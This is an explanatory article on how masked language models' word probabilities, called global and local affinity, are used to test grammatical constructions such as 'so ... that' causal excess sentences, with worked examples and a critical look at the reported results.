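# Masked-word probability as a test of grammatical knowledge in language models

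## What is a masked language model, and what is a construction?

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. For the sentence "It was ___ big that it fell over", it gives a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. English requires "so" in that gap. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "so" has apparently learned the requirement from its training text. Some linguists now use such probabilities to test grammatical knowledge. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) call the probability of the hidden word its global affinity. They used it to look for constructions, which in the linguistic field of construction grammar are learned pairings of a form with a meaning.

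### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, and rarer words are split into several. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2024) give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!". The vocabulary generally holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Developers usually derive the pieces from statistics of the training text, so a piece may not match any unit a linguist would recognise.

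The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the other tokens. The vector that comes out at each position reflects the whole context. From it the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores can be any numbers at all, and a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the score of token $w$ and $V$ is the vocabulary, then

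$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. In an invented vocabulary of three words, scores of 5 for "so", 2 for "very" and 1 for "too" give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the score of "very" rises to 5 as well, the probability of "so" drops to just under 0.5, though its own score has not changed, because each word's probability also depends on the scores of the other words.

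The network learns to produce these scores in training. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the masked training task in *BERT* (2018). They modelled it on the cloze test, a fill-in-the-gap exercise that Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in each stretch of text at random, replaces most of them with a special mask symbol, and has the network predict the originals. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, which raises the probability of the right token. BERT went through 3.3 billion words about 40 times in this way, without anyone labelling nouns or verbs for it.

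When the program has chosen a word, such as "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with the mask symbol only 80% of the time. In 10% of cases it substitutes a random word ("my dog is apple"), and in the other 10% it leaves the sentence unchanged. Devlin and colleagues did this because most practical uses of the model involve no mask symbol, and they did not want the network to depend on one. The masked-word test resembles the most common training case because the tester also puts a mask symbol in the sentence.

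A year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook AI kept BERT's masked-word task in *RoBERTa* (2019) but changed other parts of the training setup. They trained on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16, and enlarged the vocabulary from 30,000 to about 50,000 tokens. They also dropped a second task, in which BERT judged whether two passages followed one another. BERT's training data contained ten fixed maskings of each text, so each masking was repeated several times during training. RoBERTa's training program instead generated a new masking each time a text was used. Rozner and colleagues used RoBERTa for global affinity.

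### Predicting from the left only

Most well-known language models, from GPT-2 to current chatbots, are left-to-right models, which predict each token from the preceding text alone: first what follows "The", then what follows "The dog", and so on. They need no mask because the preceding text never includes the token being predicted. In a network that uses the text on both sides, information about the target word would leak into its own prediction and make the task trivial unless something hid the word. Masking prevents this but makes training less efficient, since the network learns from only 15% of the tokens on each pass. Devlin and colleagues found that a masked model needed slightly more training steps to converge than a left-to-right model.

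The difference matters a good deal for grammar. After "It was", a left-to-right model has to spread its probability over "a", "not", "very", "so" and thousands of other continuations, all of them good English. A masked model can also use the later words in the sentence that make "so" obligatory. An advantage of left-to-right models is that multiplying their successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, while masked models have no such direct way to calculate it.

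Masked models are also small and old by the field's standards. Chang and Bergen describe how research shifted after 2020 to much larger left-to-right models. Researchers in this area of linguistics still use BERT and RoBERTa, largely because these models use the context on both sides of the masked word.

### Constructions and their slots

The idea of a construction comes from a dispute about what grammar is, which Weißweiler (2025) recounts in *Computational Approaches to Construction Grammar and Morphology*. In the view associated with Noam Chomsky, speakers have a mental dictionary and a set of general rules that build both the form and the meaning of a sentence out of its words. Patterns that don't fit count as peripheral. In the 1980s, Charles Fillmore and others began to collect such patterns and argue that they should not be treated as peripheral. One of their examples was "I barely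 got up in time to eat lunch, let alone cook breakfast". English speakers understand that cooking breakfast was even less feasible than eating lunch, but this meaning is hard to derive from the ordinary meanings of "let" and "alone" plus general rules.

Construction grammar treats such a pattern as a single unit with its own meaning. Goldberg (2003), in *Constructions*, gives the usual criterion: a pattern is a construction if some aspect of its form or function does not follow strictly from its parts or from other known constructions. Many construction grammarians also include fully predictable patterns that are frequent enough for speakers to store. Everyday sentence types can be constructions too. "Liza bought a book for Zach" could mean that she bought it for someone else because Zach was too busy to do so himself, but "Liza bought Zach a book" can only mean that she intended him to have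 it. Since the main words are the same, Goldberg attributes the sense of giving to the pattern itself.

Constructions range from strings of particular words to patterns that contain no particular word. They differ in their mix of fixed slots, which only one word can fill, and open slots, which accept any word or phrase of a certain class.

| Construction | Example | Fixed slots | Open slots |
|---|---|---|---|
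| Idiom | "kick the bucket" | all three words, though the verb takes tense | none |
| Let-alone | "...eat lunch, let alone cook breakfast" | "let", "alone" | the two contrasted phrases |
| Causal excess | "It was so big that it fell over" | "so" | the adjective, the two clauses |
| Comparative correlative | "The more you think about it, the less you understand" | "the", twice | two comparatives and what follows them |
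| Noun-preposition-noun | "day after day" | none | noun, preposition, noun |
| Double object | "He baked her a muffin" | none | subject, verb, two objects |

The causal excess construction, in which the first part of the sentence causes the second, is the main test case for global affinity because it depends heavily on one fixed word, "so". Replacing "so" with "very" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

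An open slot can still restrict which words fill it. The comparative correlative takes "more", "less" or "better" after "the", but not "good". In "day after day", the second noun has to repeat the first, so once the first noun is "day", only "day" can fill the last slot, even though the construction allows other nouns. This matters for a method that hides one word at a time, because a high probability in such a slot reflects the link between the two positions.

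### Learning from exposure

According to the distributional learning hypothesis, which construction grammarians favor, people learn constructions from the statistics of the language they hear (which words occur, with which other words, and in what situations). The rival view is that children are born with principles specific to language, a "universal grammar", and that without these the central rules would be too complex to learn from examples.

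Goldberg starts with unusual constructions such as "What's that fly doing in my soup?", which suggests that the fly ought not to be there. No one supposes that this construction is innate, so children must learn it from what they hear. She argues that if they can do that, they should be able to learn the central patterns of grammar the same way, since those are more regular and more frequent. The weak point is the assumption that regular and frequent patterns are easier to learn. Her opponents hold that the central rules are hard because they are abstract, and frequency alone does not answer that objection. Goldberg does have some direct evidence. Young children's grammar is conservative and generalises slowly, as one would expect if they build it up from examples. Weißweiler also cites later experiments by Goldberg in which children quickly picked up invented constructions without anyone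 correcting their mistakes.

The hypothesis requires that the information be present in the language and that learners be able to extract it. Experiments with children mostly test the second requirement. For a long time, linguists could test the first only by counting.

### Counting words in a corpus

Stefanowitsch and Gries (2003), in *Collostructions*, set out collostructional analysis, which measures how strongly a construction attracts or repels particular words in one of its slots. Their first example is the pattern "(something) waiting to happen". The British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English, contains 35 instances, and 14 of them have "accident" in the noun slot. "Accident" occurs 8,620 times in the whole corpus, which Stefanowitsch and Gries treat as containing 10,206,300 constructions of the relevant size. If the noun and the pattern were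 unrelated, they would be expected to occur together 35 × 8,620 / 10,206,300 times, or about 0.03 times, and the chance of a count as high as 14 would be around 2 in 10³⁴ by Fisher's exact test. "Disaster" is a close second, with 12 instances.

Correcting for overall frequency can reverse a ranking. In sentences such as "He tricked me into employing him", the verb "force" occurs 101 times and "trick" only 92, but "trick" has by far the stronger attraction to the construction because it is much rarer elsewhere.

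The method caught on, and the *Introduction to the special issue on collostructions* that marked its first 20 years counts hundreds of papers. In the same issue, John Newman re-examined "waiting to happen" using 735 instances from a billion words of American English, and found that the same two nouns ranked highest. The finer distinctions in such rankings are less reliable. Gilquin and Gries (2025), in *Collostructional Analysis*, point out that the usual score mixes how frequent a combination is with how exclusive it is. The score also ignores how evenly the examples are spread across the corpus. In one case, "fold" and "process" looked typical of commands although all the examples came from a single file out of 500. Early attempts to put margins of error on the scores suggest that many published rankings are less clear-cut than they look.

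Corpora have a more basic limit that better statistics would not remove. They record what people said, not what they would have said in a different context. A corpus cannot show whether the writer of "It was so big that it fell over" used "so" because of "that it fell over" or would probably have used it anyway. To find out, one would have to remove "that it fell over" and have the same writer fill the gap before "big" again. Searching for similar sentences helps a little, but they differ in other ways too, and most sentences of more than a few words occur only once.

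Researchers can test a language model on any sentence they choose. They can delete "that it fell over", change "big" to "small", or hide a second word, and measure how the probability of "so" changes. Rozner and colleagues give this as their main reason for using models rather than corpora. The results describe the model's estimate of English and are only as good as that estimate.

### A stand-in for the learner or for the language

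Linguists use models in two ways, and the same result means different things in each. Some treat the model as a learner, roughly comparable to a child, and study its answers to questions or its internal vectors to find out what it has acquired. To them, success shows that a general-purpose learner with no built-in grammar can acquire the construction from text. The comparison with children is only as good as the resemblance between the two learners, and that resemblance is weaker when a network has processed billions of words, far more than a child hears.

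Rozner and colleagues treat the model as a stand-in for the language the learner hears. They study how context shifts word probabilities and set aside how the network computes them. If RoBERTa's predictions distinguish one construction from another, the cues that distinguish them must have been in its training text, because it had nothing else to learn from. A failure to distinguish them is harder to interpret, because the cues might be missing from the language or the network might have failed to learn them.

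RoBERTa is a suitable summary of which words go together in English. It is a poor imitation of a listener, because it uses the words on both sides of a gap and listeners can't use words they have not yet heard. Its modest ability is an advantage, because if a weak model picks up a distinction, the cues are probably not very faint. Its training data are also known, and include books, Wikipedia, news articles, web pages and story-like text. This is an enormous amount of written English, and it differs a good deal from what a small child hears. Rozner and colleagues acknowledge the gap in quantity, but note that children can partly compensate because they act on the world and join in conversations, which gives them some influence over the language they hear.

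## How is global affinity calculated and turned into a classifier?

To find the global affinity of a word, a researcher replaces it with the mask symbol, runs the model once on the sentence, and looks up the probability the model gives to the original word. Rozner and colleagues write this as

$$P^{(i)}_{s\setminus\{i\}}(w_i)$$

where $s$ is the sentence, $w_i$ is its $i$-th word, and $s\setminus\{i\}$ is the sentence with that word masked. $P^{(i)}$ is the full list of probabilities for position $i$, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and $(w_i)$ picks out the entry for the original word.

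### A worked example

The example below uses the sentence "It was ___ big that it fell over" and a vocabulary of only three words. The scores are invented, and the softmax turns them into probabilities.

| Word | Raw score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 9 | 8,103 | 0.976 |
| too | 5 | 148 | 0.018 |
| very | 4 | 55 | 0.007 |

The global affinity of "so" is 0.976. If the writer had typed "very" instead, the model would receive the same masked sentence and produce the same probabilities, but the global affinity would be 0.007, the probability of "very".

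If "so" scores four points higher than "too", it is about 55 times as probable. But when a word's probability is already close to 1, it barely changes even if the raw score rises a lot. For example, raising the score of "so" from 9 to 12 only moves its probability from 0.976 to 0.999.

Calculating the global affinity of every word in a sentence of $n$ words takes $n$ runs of the model, because each run hides only one word. This takes little computation. Rozner and colleagues ran all the experiments in their paper in less than an hour, using the large version of RoBERTa on a laptop and a single graphics processor. They tested only words that are single tokens, because the model gives no single probability for a word of several tokens.

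Left-to-right models have no direct equivalent of global affinity, because they predict the gap without using the words after it. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) therefore gives global affinities only for masked models (BERT and newer ones such as ModernBERT), although it also tests left-to-right models in other ways. In principle, one could put every vocabulary item into the gap, have a left-to-right model compute the probability of each complete sentence, and divide the probability of the original sentence by the total, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require scoring 50,000 sentences for each gap.

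### Setting a threshold

Choosing a threshold turns a probability into a classifier. The causal excess construction requires "so", but in other sentences, such as "I was so certain that I saw you", a writer could replace it with "very". If the model has learned this difference, the global affinity of "so" should be high where the word is obligatory and lower where it is optional. The classifier then labels a sentence as causal excess if the score is above the threshold, and as something else if it is below. With a threshold of 0.78, Rozner and colleagues classified about 98% of their test sentences correctly.

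The threshold is the only number to adjust in this classifier, and RoBERTa received no sentences labelled as causal excess. Most classifiers instead learn by adjusting many weights until their outputs match labelled examples. Labels can still affect the result here through the choice of threshold. Rozner and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.78, and picking a threshold by looking at the labelled test sentences makes a method look a little better than it is. This can't have mattered much here, since they found that any value between 0.6 and 0.9 separated the sentences about equally well.

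The researcher also has to know beforehand that "so" is the word to mask, and every sentence has to contain "so ... that" already. This kind of classifier chooses between alternatives that linguists have described, and it would not discover the construction in raw text.

### ROC curves and AUC

The best threshold varies from model to model. A weaker model tends to spread its probability over more words, so a threshold of 0.78 may be too strict for it even if it ranks the sentences correctly. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve deals with this by using every possible threshold. For each one, it plots the share of positive cases that score above the threshold (the true positive rate) against the share of negative cases that do (the false positive rate).

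Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three sentences in which "so" is obligatory have global affinities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, and three in which it is optional have 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Obligatory "so" above it | Optional "so" above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.97 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.78 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.72 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
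| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The AUC is the area under the resulting curve, which here is 8/9, or about 0.89. Comparing pairs gives the same number. There are nine ways to pair an obligatory case with an optional one, and the obligatory case scores higher in eight of them. In the exception, the obligatory case scores 0.70 and the optional one 0.75. In general, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

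A classifier can achieve high accuracy by always giving the more common answer, but this does not raise its AUC. Rozner and colleagues used AUC to evaluate global affinity on MAGPIE, a collection of sentences containing phrases such as "nuts and bolts", which annotators had marked as figurative or literal. They analysed about 34,000 figurative sentences and 10,000 literal ones, so a program that always answered "figurative" would be right about 77% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. Global affinity reached 0.71, modestly better than chance.

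An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the cases backwards. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, applied the idiom test to eight models trained on 10 or 100 million words. Seven of them scored below 0.5 because they usually gave higher probabilities to the words of literal uses, the opposite of what the test assumes. The lowest AUC was 0.34, which reversing the rule would turn into 0.66.

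The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so judging whether a model has learned that "so" is obligatory also requires the probabilities themselves. A model that gave "so" a probability of 0.05 wherever English requires it and 0.02 wherever it is optional would have a perfect AUC of 1, yet it would put 95% of its probability on other words in sentences where only "so" is grammatical.

### Local affinity

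A high global affinity does not reveal which part of the context is responsible. In "It was so big that it fell over", one might suspect the word "that". To check, a researcher can hide "so" and record the prediction for its position, then hide "that" as well and see how much the prediction changes. Rozner and colleagues call the size of this change local affinity. For the effect of word $i$ on the prediction at position $j$, the formula is

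$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(P^{(j)}_{s\setminus\{j\}},\; P^{(j)}_{s\setminus\{i,j\}}\right)$$

(Their later BabyLM paper swaps the two indices, so $a_{i,j}$ there is the effect of word $j$ on position $i$.)

JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which Jianhua Lin proposed in 1991. One first averages the two distributions $P$ and $Q$ to get a mixture $M$, and then measures how far each of them is from that mixture. In the notation of infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a page of software documentation,

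$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up $P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}$ over all words $w$.

For an invented case, let the only candidates be "so" and "very". With "that" visible, the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With "that" hidden, it gives them 0.5 each. The mixture is (0.7, 0.3), and the calculation goes as follows:

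$$D(P \parallel M) = 0.9\log_2\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.168$$

$$D(Q \parallel M) = 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.126$$

The average of the two is about 0.147 bits. The scale runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no words in common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between $P$ and $Q$ would be less convenient, because it depends on which distribution comes first and has no upper limit. A single word with near-zero probability in one prediction can dominate the result.

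Hiding "that" changes the sentence less than deleting it, because the mask symbol still marks where a word belongs and the model may be able to guess the word from the rest of the sentence. A low local affinity can therefore mean that the hidden word was easy to guess, even if it matters a good deal to the grammar.

### The affinity matrix

Repeating the calculation for every pair of words gives an $n \times n$ grid of numbers, the affinity matrix. Each column lists how much hiding each of the other words affects the prediction at one position. In a sentence with two "that" clauses, for instance, one can check which "that" goes with "so" by looking at the column for "so". The diagonal is always zero because hiding the same word twice changes nothing.

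The matrix is not symmetric, because word A can have a large effect on the prediction for word B while B has hardly any effect on the prediction for A. Suppose that the last two words of "She read these books" could only be "these books", "the books" or "the book", with invented probabilities of 0.10, 0.36 and 0.54. If "these" is visible, the noun has to be "books", because "these" requires a plural. Hiding "these" lowers the probability of "books" from 1 to 0.46, a local affinity of about 0.34 bits. Hiding "books" only lowers the probability of "these" from 0.22 to 0.10, a local affinity of about 0.02 bits, because "books" can also follow "the".

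All these comparisons make the matrix take more computation. Rozner and colleagues count $n + n^2$ runs of the model for a sentence of $n$ words, compared with $n$ for global affinity. For the eight words of "It was so big that it fell over", that is 72 runs compared with 8. But 36 would be enough, because one run with two words hidden produces predictions for both positions, and the diagonal needs no runs. Either way, the number of runs grows with the square of the sentence length, which is manageable for single sentences but would be a problem for long documents.

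### Where the measures come from

Rozner and colleagues built on perturbed masking, which Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Perturbed Masking* (2020). Until then, researchers had mostly looked for grammar in language models with probes, which are small networks trained to extract information such as a verb's subject from the model's internal vectors. When a probe succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the information was already in the model or the probe learned the task itself. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by not training a probe. They masked one word of a sentence in BERT, then also masked a second, and measured how much the output for the first masked word changed.

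They tried measuring the change as the distance between the two vectors for that position and as the difference in the probability of the original word. With the vector distance, some of the results closely resembled grammatical structure. In a sentence containing "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", the words "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions". But the effects between "transitions" and "media", which belong to the same small phrase, were far stronger than those between "transitions" and "on", which begins a new phrase.

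Wu and colleagues then used these numbers to build dependency trees, diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. On a set of 1,000 sentences, the vector distance found the right link for 41.7% of words, compared with 35.0% for a rule that always chose the next word and 34.1% for the difference in probability. The last result is slightly discouraging for a method based on probabilities, though local affinity compares the probabilities of all words, whereas Wu and colleagues' version used only one.

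A year later, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, compared the same two probabilities by taking the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\mathrm{CPMI}(w_i; w_j) = \log \frac{p(w_i \mid W_{-i})}{p(w_i \mid W_{-i,j})}$$

$W_{-i}$ is the sentence with word $i$ masked, so the numerator is the global affinity of $w_i$. The denominator is the probability of the same word when word $j$ is masked too. CPMI stands for contextualized pointwise mutual information. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more probable one word becomes when another is present, and Hoover and colleagues' version measures this within a particular sentence.

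The "so" and "very" example above shows how the measures differ. Revealing "that" raised the probability of "so" from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered the probability of "very" from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Measure | If the original word was "so" | If it was "very" |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability (Wu and colleagues) | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| CPMI (Hoover and colleagues) | +0.85 bits | −2.32 bits |
| Local affinity (Rozner and colleagues) | 0.147 bits | 0.147 bits |

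Local affinity is the same in both columns because it compares the two predictions as wholes, and the word at the target position is hidden in both. It measures how much "that" affects the prediction at that position. Whether "that" makes the original word more or less likely has to be determined from the word's own probabilities.

Pointwise mutual information should also be symmetric. For "these books" it is 1.12 bits whichever word one starts from. Hoover and colleagues point out that estimates from a masked model need not be symmetric, because training does not force the predictions at different positions to be consistent. They calculated the value in both directions and added the two results.

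Hoover and colleagues also built trees, for 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and compared them with trees drawn by linguists. The large version of BERT got 47% of the links right. Random trees got 22%, but linking each word to its neighbour got 49%. BERT found 81% of the links between neighbouring words but only 13% of the longer ones. They concluded that statistical dependence between words, at least as these models estimate it, is a poor guide to grammatical dependence.

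That result is a good reason not to treat an affinity matrix as a map of a sentence's grammar. Rozner and colleagues mostly use the matrix for an easier test. They choose a construction that linguists have already described, predict which of its words should affect each other, and check whether the entries for those pairs of words are high.

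## Can the score tell apart three kinds of "so ... that" sentence?

At least three English constructions combine "so", an adjective and a "that" clause. They look alike but differ in meaning, and only the causal excess construction requires "so".

| Construction | Example | What causes what | Without "so" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal excess | "It was so big that it fell over" | The size caused the fall | Ungrammatical |
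| Affective | "I was so happy that I was freed" | Being freed caused the happiness | "I was happy that I was freed" |
| Epistemic | "I was so certain that I saw you" | Neither caused the other | "I was certain that I saw you" |

Affective adjectives name feelings ("happy", "proud"), and epistemic adjectives describe how sure someone is ("certain", "confident"). The global affinity of "so" should be high only in causal excess sentences. Rozner and colleagues chose this test because Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Constructions Are So Difficult ...* that much larger models could not reliably distinguish the three kinds of sentence.

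### Why "big" needs "so" and "happy" does not

Linguists say that a word licenses a phrase when it allows that kind of phrase to accompany it. "Hear" licenses an object and "yawn" doesn't, so "The student heard the lecture" is fine but "The student yawned the lecture" is not. In the affective and epistemic examples, "happy" and "certain" license the "that" clause. The word "so" only adds emphasis there, and "very" would work too. "Big" doesn't license a "that" clause, so the clause in "It was so big that it fell over" depends on "so".

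Arnold and Sadler (2013), in *Displaced Dependent Constructions*, summarise Paul Kay and Ivan Sag's analysis of this dependency. In that analysis, "so" requires a "that" clause, which must follow the adjective and anything attached to it. Several words can therefore separate "so" from "that", as in "so upset by the film that we left early". Other degree words have their own requirements. "Too" takes an infinitive, so "too complex to understand" is grammatical and "too complex that we can understand" is not.

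"Sufficiently" can also license the clause, as in Arnold and Sadler's example "The problems were sufficiently complex that we gave up". A perfect model would assign a little probability to "sufficiently", but this should hardly affect the test because "so" is far more common.

A bigger complication is that the adjective does not determine the construction. "I was so happy that I cried" is causal excess, because the happiness caused the crying. "I was very happy that I cried" is also grammatical, but it means that the speaker was glad to have cried. One sentence can even contain both kinds of clause, as in "I was so happy that I was freed that I cried". In "I was so happy that I cried", "so" is obligatory only if the writer means that the happiness caused the crying. A model can therefore predict the hidden "so" confidently only if the rest of the sentence makes that meaning much more likely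 than the other one, whereas with "big" the grammar alone is enough.

### The sentences and the trained classifiers

Zhou and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Amazon reviews for "so [adjective] that" sentences and grouped them by adjective. For 111 adjectives, they found a pair of sentences, one causal excess and one affective or epistemic. "Frustrated", for example, occurs in "he became so frustrated that he left the room" and in "I am so frustrated that a $500 purchase brought such short lived joy". They added 101 sentences with adjectives such as "abrupt", which cannot take a "that" clause of their own, so these sentences can only be causal excess. The full set has 323 sentences, 212 of them causal excess. They left out related patterns such as "so many people that the police came", so the results apply only to adjectives that follow verbs like "be" and "become".

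They then extracted vectors from the last layer of Llama 2, a left-to-right model from Meta, and ada-002, an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors. They used these vectors to train perceptrons, simple classifiers that learn a weight for each number in the vector. Each perceptron was trained to distinguish two of the constructions. The researchers repeated examples of the rarer construction until both were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. They also used different adjectives in the training and test sentences, to stop the perceptron from memorising which adjective goes with which label.

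Rozner and colleagues give the exact accuracies, which they obtained from Zhou:

| Input to the classifier | Causal excess or epistemic? | Causal excess or affective? | Affective or epistemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002, whole sentence | 79.3% | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama 2, whole sentence | 86.5% | 86.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2, adjective only | 68.5% | 68.0% | 84.3% |

The adjective-only results for causal excess were bound to be poor. Llama 2 computes each word's vector from that word and the text before it, so the vector for "happy" in "I was so happy" is the same whether the sentence continues "that I cried" or "that I was freed". The classifier therefore had no information about the "that" clause. It presumably reached 68% by using differences in the words before the adjective. A baseline that used only a list of the words in each sentence did slightly better.

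The whole-sentence vectors do include the clause, and with Llama 2 they raised accuracy to 86.5%. This is well above chance, but about one sentence in seven was still misclassified, even after training on labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues got worse results when they asked chatbots what follows from such sentences, and they concluded that the models do not adequately represent what the constructions mean.

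### The test with RoBERTa

Rozner and colleagues used the same 323 sentences but did no training. They hid "so" in each sentence and recorded the probability RoBERTa gave it. Their software failed on 46 sentences, partly because of punctuation and partly because of faults in the data. That left 277, of which 183 were causal excess, 70 affective and 24 epistemic. They report classifying 272 of the 277 (98.2%) correctly with the threshold at 0.78. All five errors were causal excess sentences in which "so" scored too low.

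Labelling every sentence causal excess would get 183 of 277 right, or 66%, so 98.2% is less impressive than it would be on a balanced set. But the imbalance does not explain the result, because RoBERTa's scores were right for every affective and epistemic sentence that the researchers counted and for about 97% of the causal excess ones. If the two groups were weighted equally, as they were for the perceptrons, the accuracy would be slightly higher, at 98.6%.

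Another problem with the comparison is that the perceptrons' figures cover only causal excess sentences with adjectives that also license a clause, such as "happy". RoBERTa's 183 include at least 70 with adjectives like "abrupt", which are easier because only "so" or a rare synonym fits. This doesn't matter much either. At most 101 of the sentences are of the easy kind. Removing them all would leave 176, and even if all five errors were among those, the accuracy would still be 97%.

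The result also does not depend on the choice of 0.78 as the threshold. In their follow-up on smaller models, Rozner and colleagues ran RoBERTa on 288 of the sentences and found an AUC of 0.994. These included 15 sentences that the first study had dropped, some with awkward punctuation, so the high accuracy did not come from leaving out difficult examples, at least among those 15.

### The eleven disputed sentences

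The figure of 272 depends on changes to the labels. When Rozner and colleagues first ran the test, 11 sentences came out wrong: eight causal excess, two affective and one epistemic. They reread these and decided that three had the wrong label and three more were unclear or not valid English. They changed the three labels and dropped the three unclear sentences, which left five errors. (They still give the total as 277. Without the dropped sentences it would be 269 of 274, which is also 98.2%.)

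The new labels look right. "This was so funny that I had to buy another copy" was originally labeled affective, but the reviewer bought another copy because it was funny. That makes the sentence causal excess, so RoBERTa was right to give "so" a high probability. "Pop feels so bad that Lucky lost it" was originally labeled causal excess, but Pop feels bad because Lucky lost it, not the other way around. That makes the sentence affective, so the low probability for "so" was also correct.

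It is harder to justify dropping the sentence "the belief was once so widespread that the Sumatran rhino ate fire", which was labeled "epistemic" and in which RoBERTa gave "so" a high probability. Rozner and colleagues called it unclear because it can seem to mean that the rhino ate fire as a result of the belief. But the writer obviously meant that people believed the rhino ate fire. The "that" clause belongs to "belief", not "widespread", so "epistemic" is a poor label, but the sentence certainly isn't causal excess. A strict marker could count the high probability as an error. It fits only the absurd reading, which suggests that RoBERTa was responding more to the sentence's form than to its meaning.

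The larger problem is that Rozner and colleagues seem to have reviewed only the sentences where the classifier disagreed with the label. Correcting only those labels can turn an error into a success but never the reverse. The label and the classifier may both be wrong on some of the other 266 sentences, and nobody would have noticed. If 1% of those labels were wrong, that would add about three errors and lower the accuracy to around 97%. They could have avoided this bias by having someone recheck all the labels without knowing the scores.

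With the original labels, RoBERTa gets 266 of 277 right, or 96.0%. This figure is the better one to compare with the perceptrons' 86.5%, since Zhou and colleagues also used the original labels. The gap is still large, and RoBERTa had no training examples for this task.

Some of the five remaining errors may not be failures of the model. Two of them are "a friend was so adamant that I tried it" and "I was so confident that I made changes on my own". With "so" hidden, the second could easily be "I was very confident that I made changes on my own", meaning that the speaker was sure of having made them. The hidden word was the only clear sign of causal excess. A person filling the gap might well hesitate too, and in that case a middling probability is the right answer. Giving people the same sentences with the gap would test this, but Rozner and colleagues say in their follow-up that no one had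 yet directly compared affinity scores with human behaviour.

### What the separation is evidence of

The test gives good evidence that RoBERTa detects when "so" is obligatory. This requires using both the adjective and a clause later in the sentence. For adjectives like "happy", RoBERTa must also distinguish clauses that are likely to be results from those that are likely to be reasons.

Rozner and colleagues go somewhat further, describing the separation as strong evidence that language models "retrieve and use meanings" that belong to patterns of several words. Leonie Weissweiler, who worked on both the perceptron study and the RoBERTa study, is more cautious. She, Köksal and Schütze write in *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for the Caused-Motion Construction* that the RoBERTa experiments do not test understanding and show only that the constructions can be told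 apart. The cautious reading fits the evidence better, because a model could learn from text that "big" followed by "that" goes with "so", and that "cried" often follows "so happy that I", without representing that the size caused the fall or that the happiness caused the tears.

The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues mostly tested whether models draw the right conclusions from the sentences, while the probability of "so" depends on which words English allows in the gap.

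### Sentences with several "that" clauses

Rozner and colleagues also used local affinity to find out which clause makes "so" probable. They tested sentences with more than one "that", such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". Here "excited" licenses the first "that" clause, which gives the reason for the excitement, while the second, which gives the result, needs "so". If RoBERTa links "so" to the right clause, hiding the second "that" should change its prediction for "so" more than hiding the first.

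Hiding the second "that" should lower the probability of "so", because "and" could take its place, as in "I was ___ excited that I saw you and I told my Mom", and "very" would then fit as well. Hiding the first "that" should have less effect. "When" could take its place, but "that I told my Mom" would still require "so".

Rozner and colleagues made 31 such sentences, starting from causal excess sentences in Zhou and colleagues' collection and adding further "that" clauses where necessary. In all 31, "so" had its highest local affinity with the "that" that begins the result clause. One sentence has five "that" clauses:

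- John worked so hard on helping his friend argue for a resolution (three clauses about the argument and the resolution)
- **that** he was too tired to debate the topic himself (with one more clause about the topic).

The right "that" is the fourth of five, so a rule that picked the first, last or nearest one would fail. Its local affinity with "so" was more than a hundred times as high as for any other "that" in the sentence. Some other test sentences contain two causal excess constructions, such as one about a man who was so thankful that he wept and bit his finger so hard that he bled. In these sentences, each "so" was correctly matched with its own "that".

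This is useful evidence because it links the prediction to the dependency linguists describe, even over a long distance. If the model had assigned the hidden "so" a high probability for an unrelated reason, such as an emotional tone, hiding the right "that" would have made little difference.

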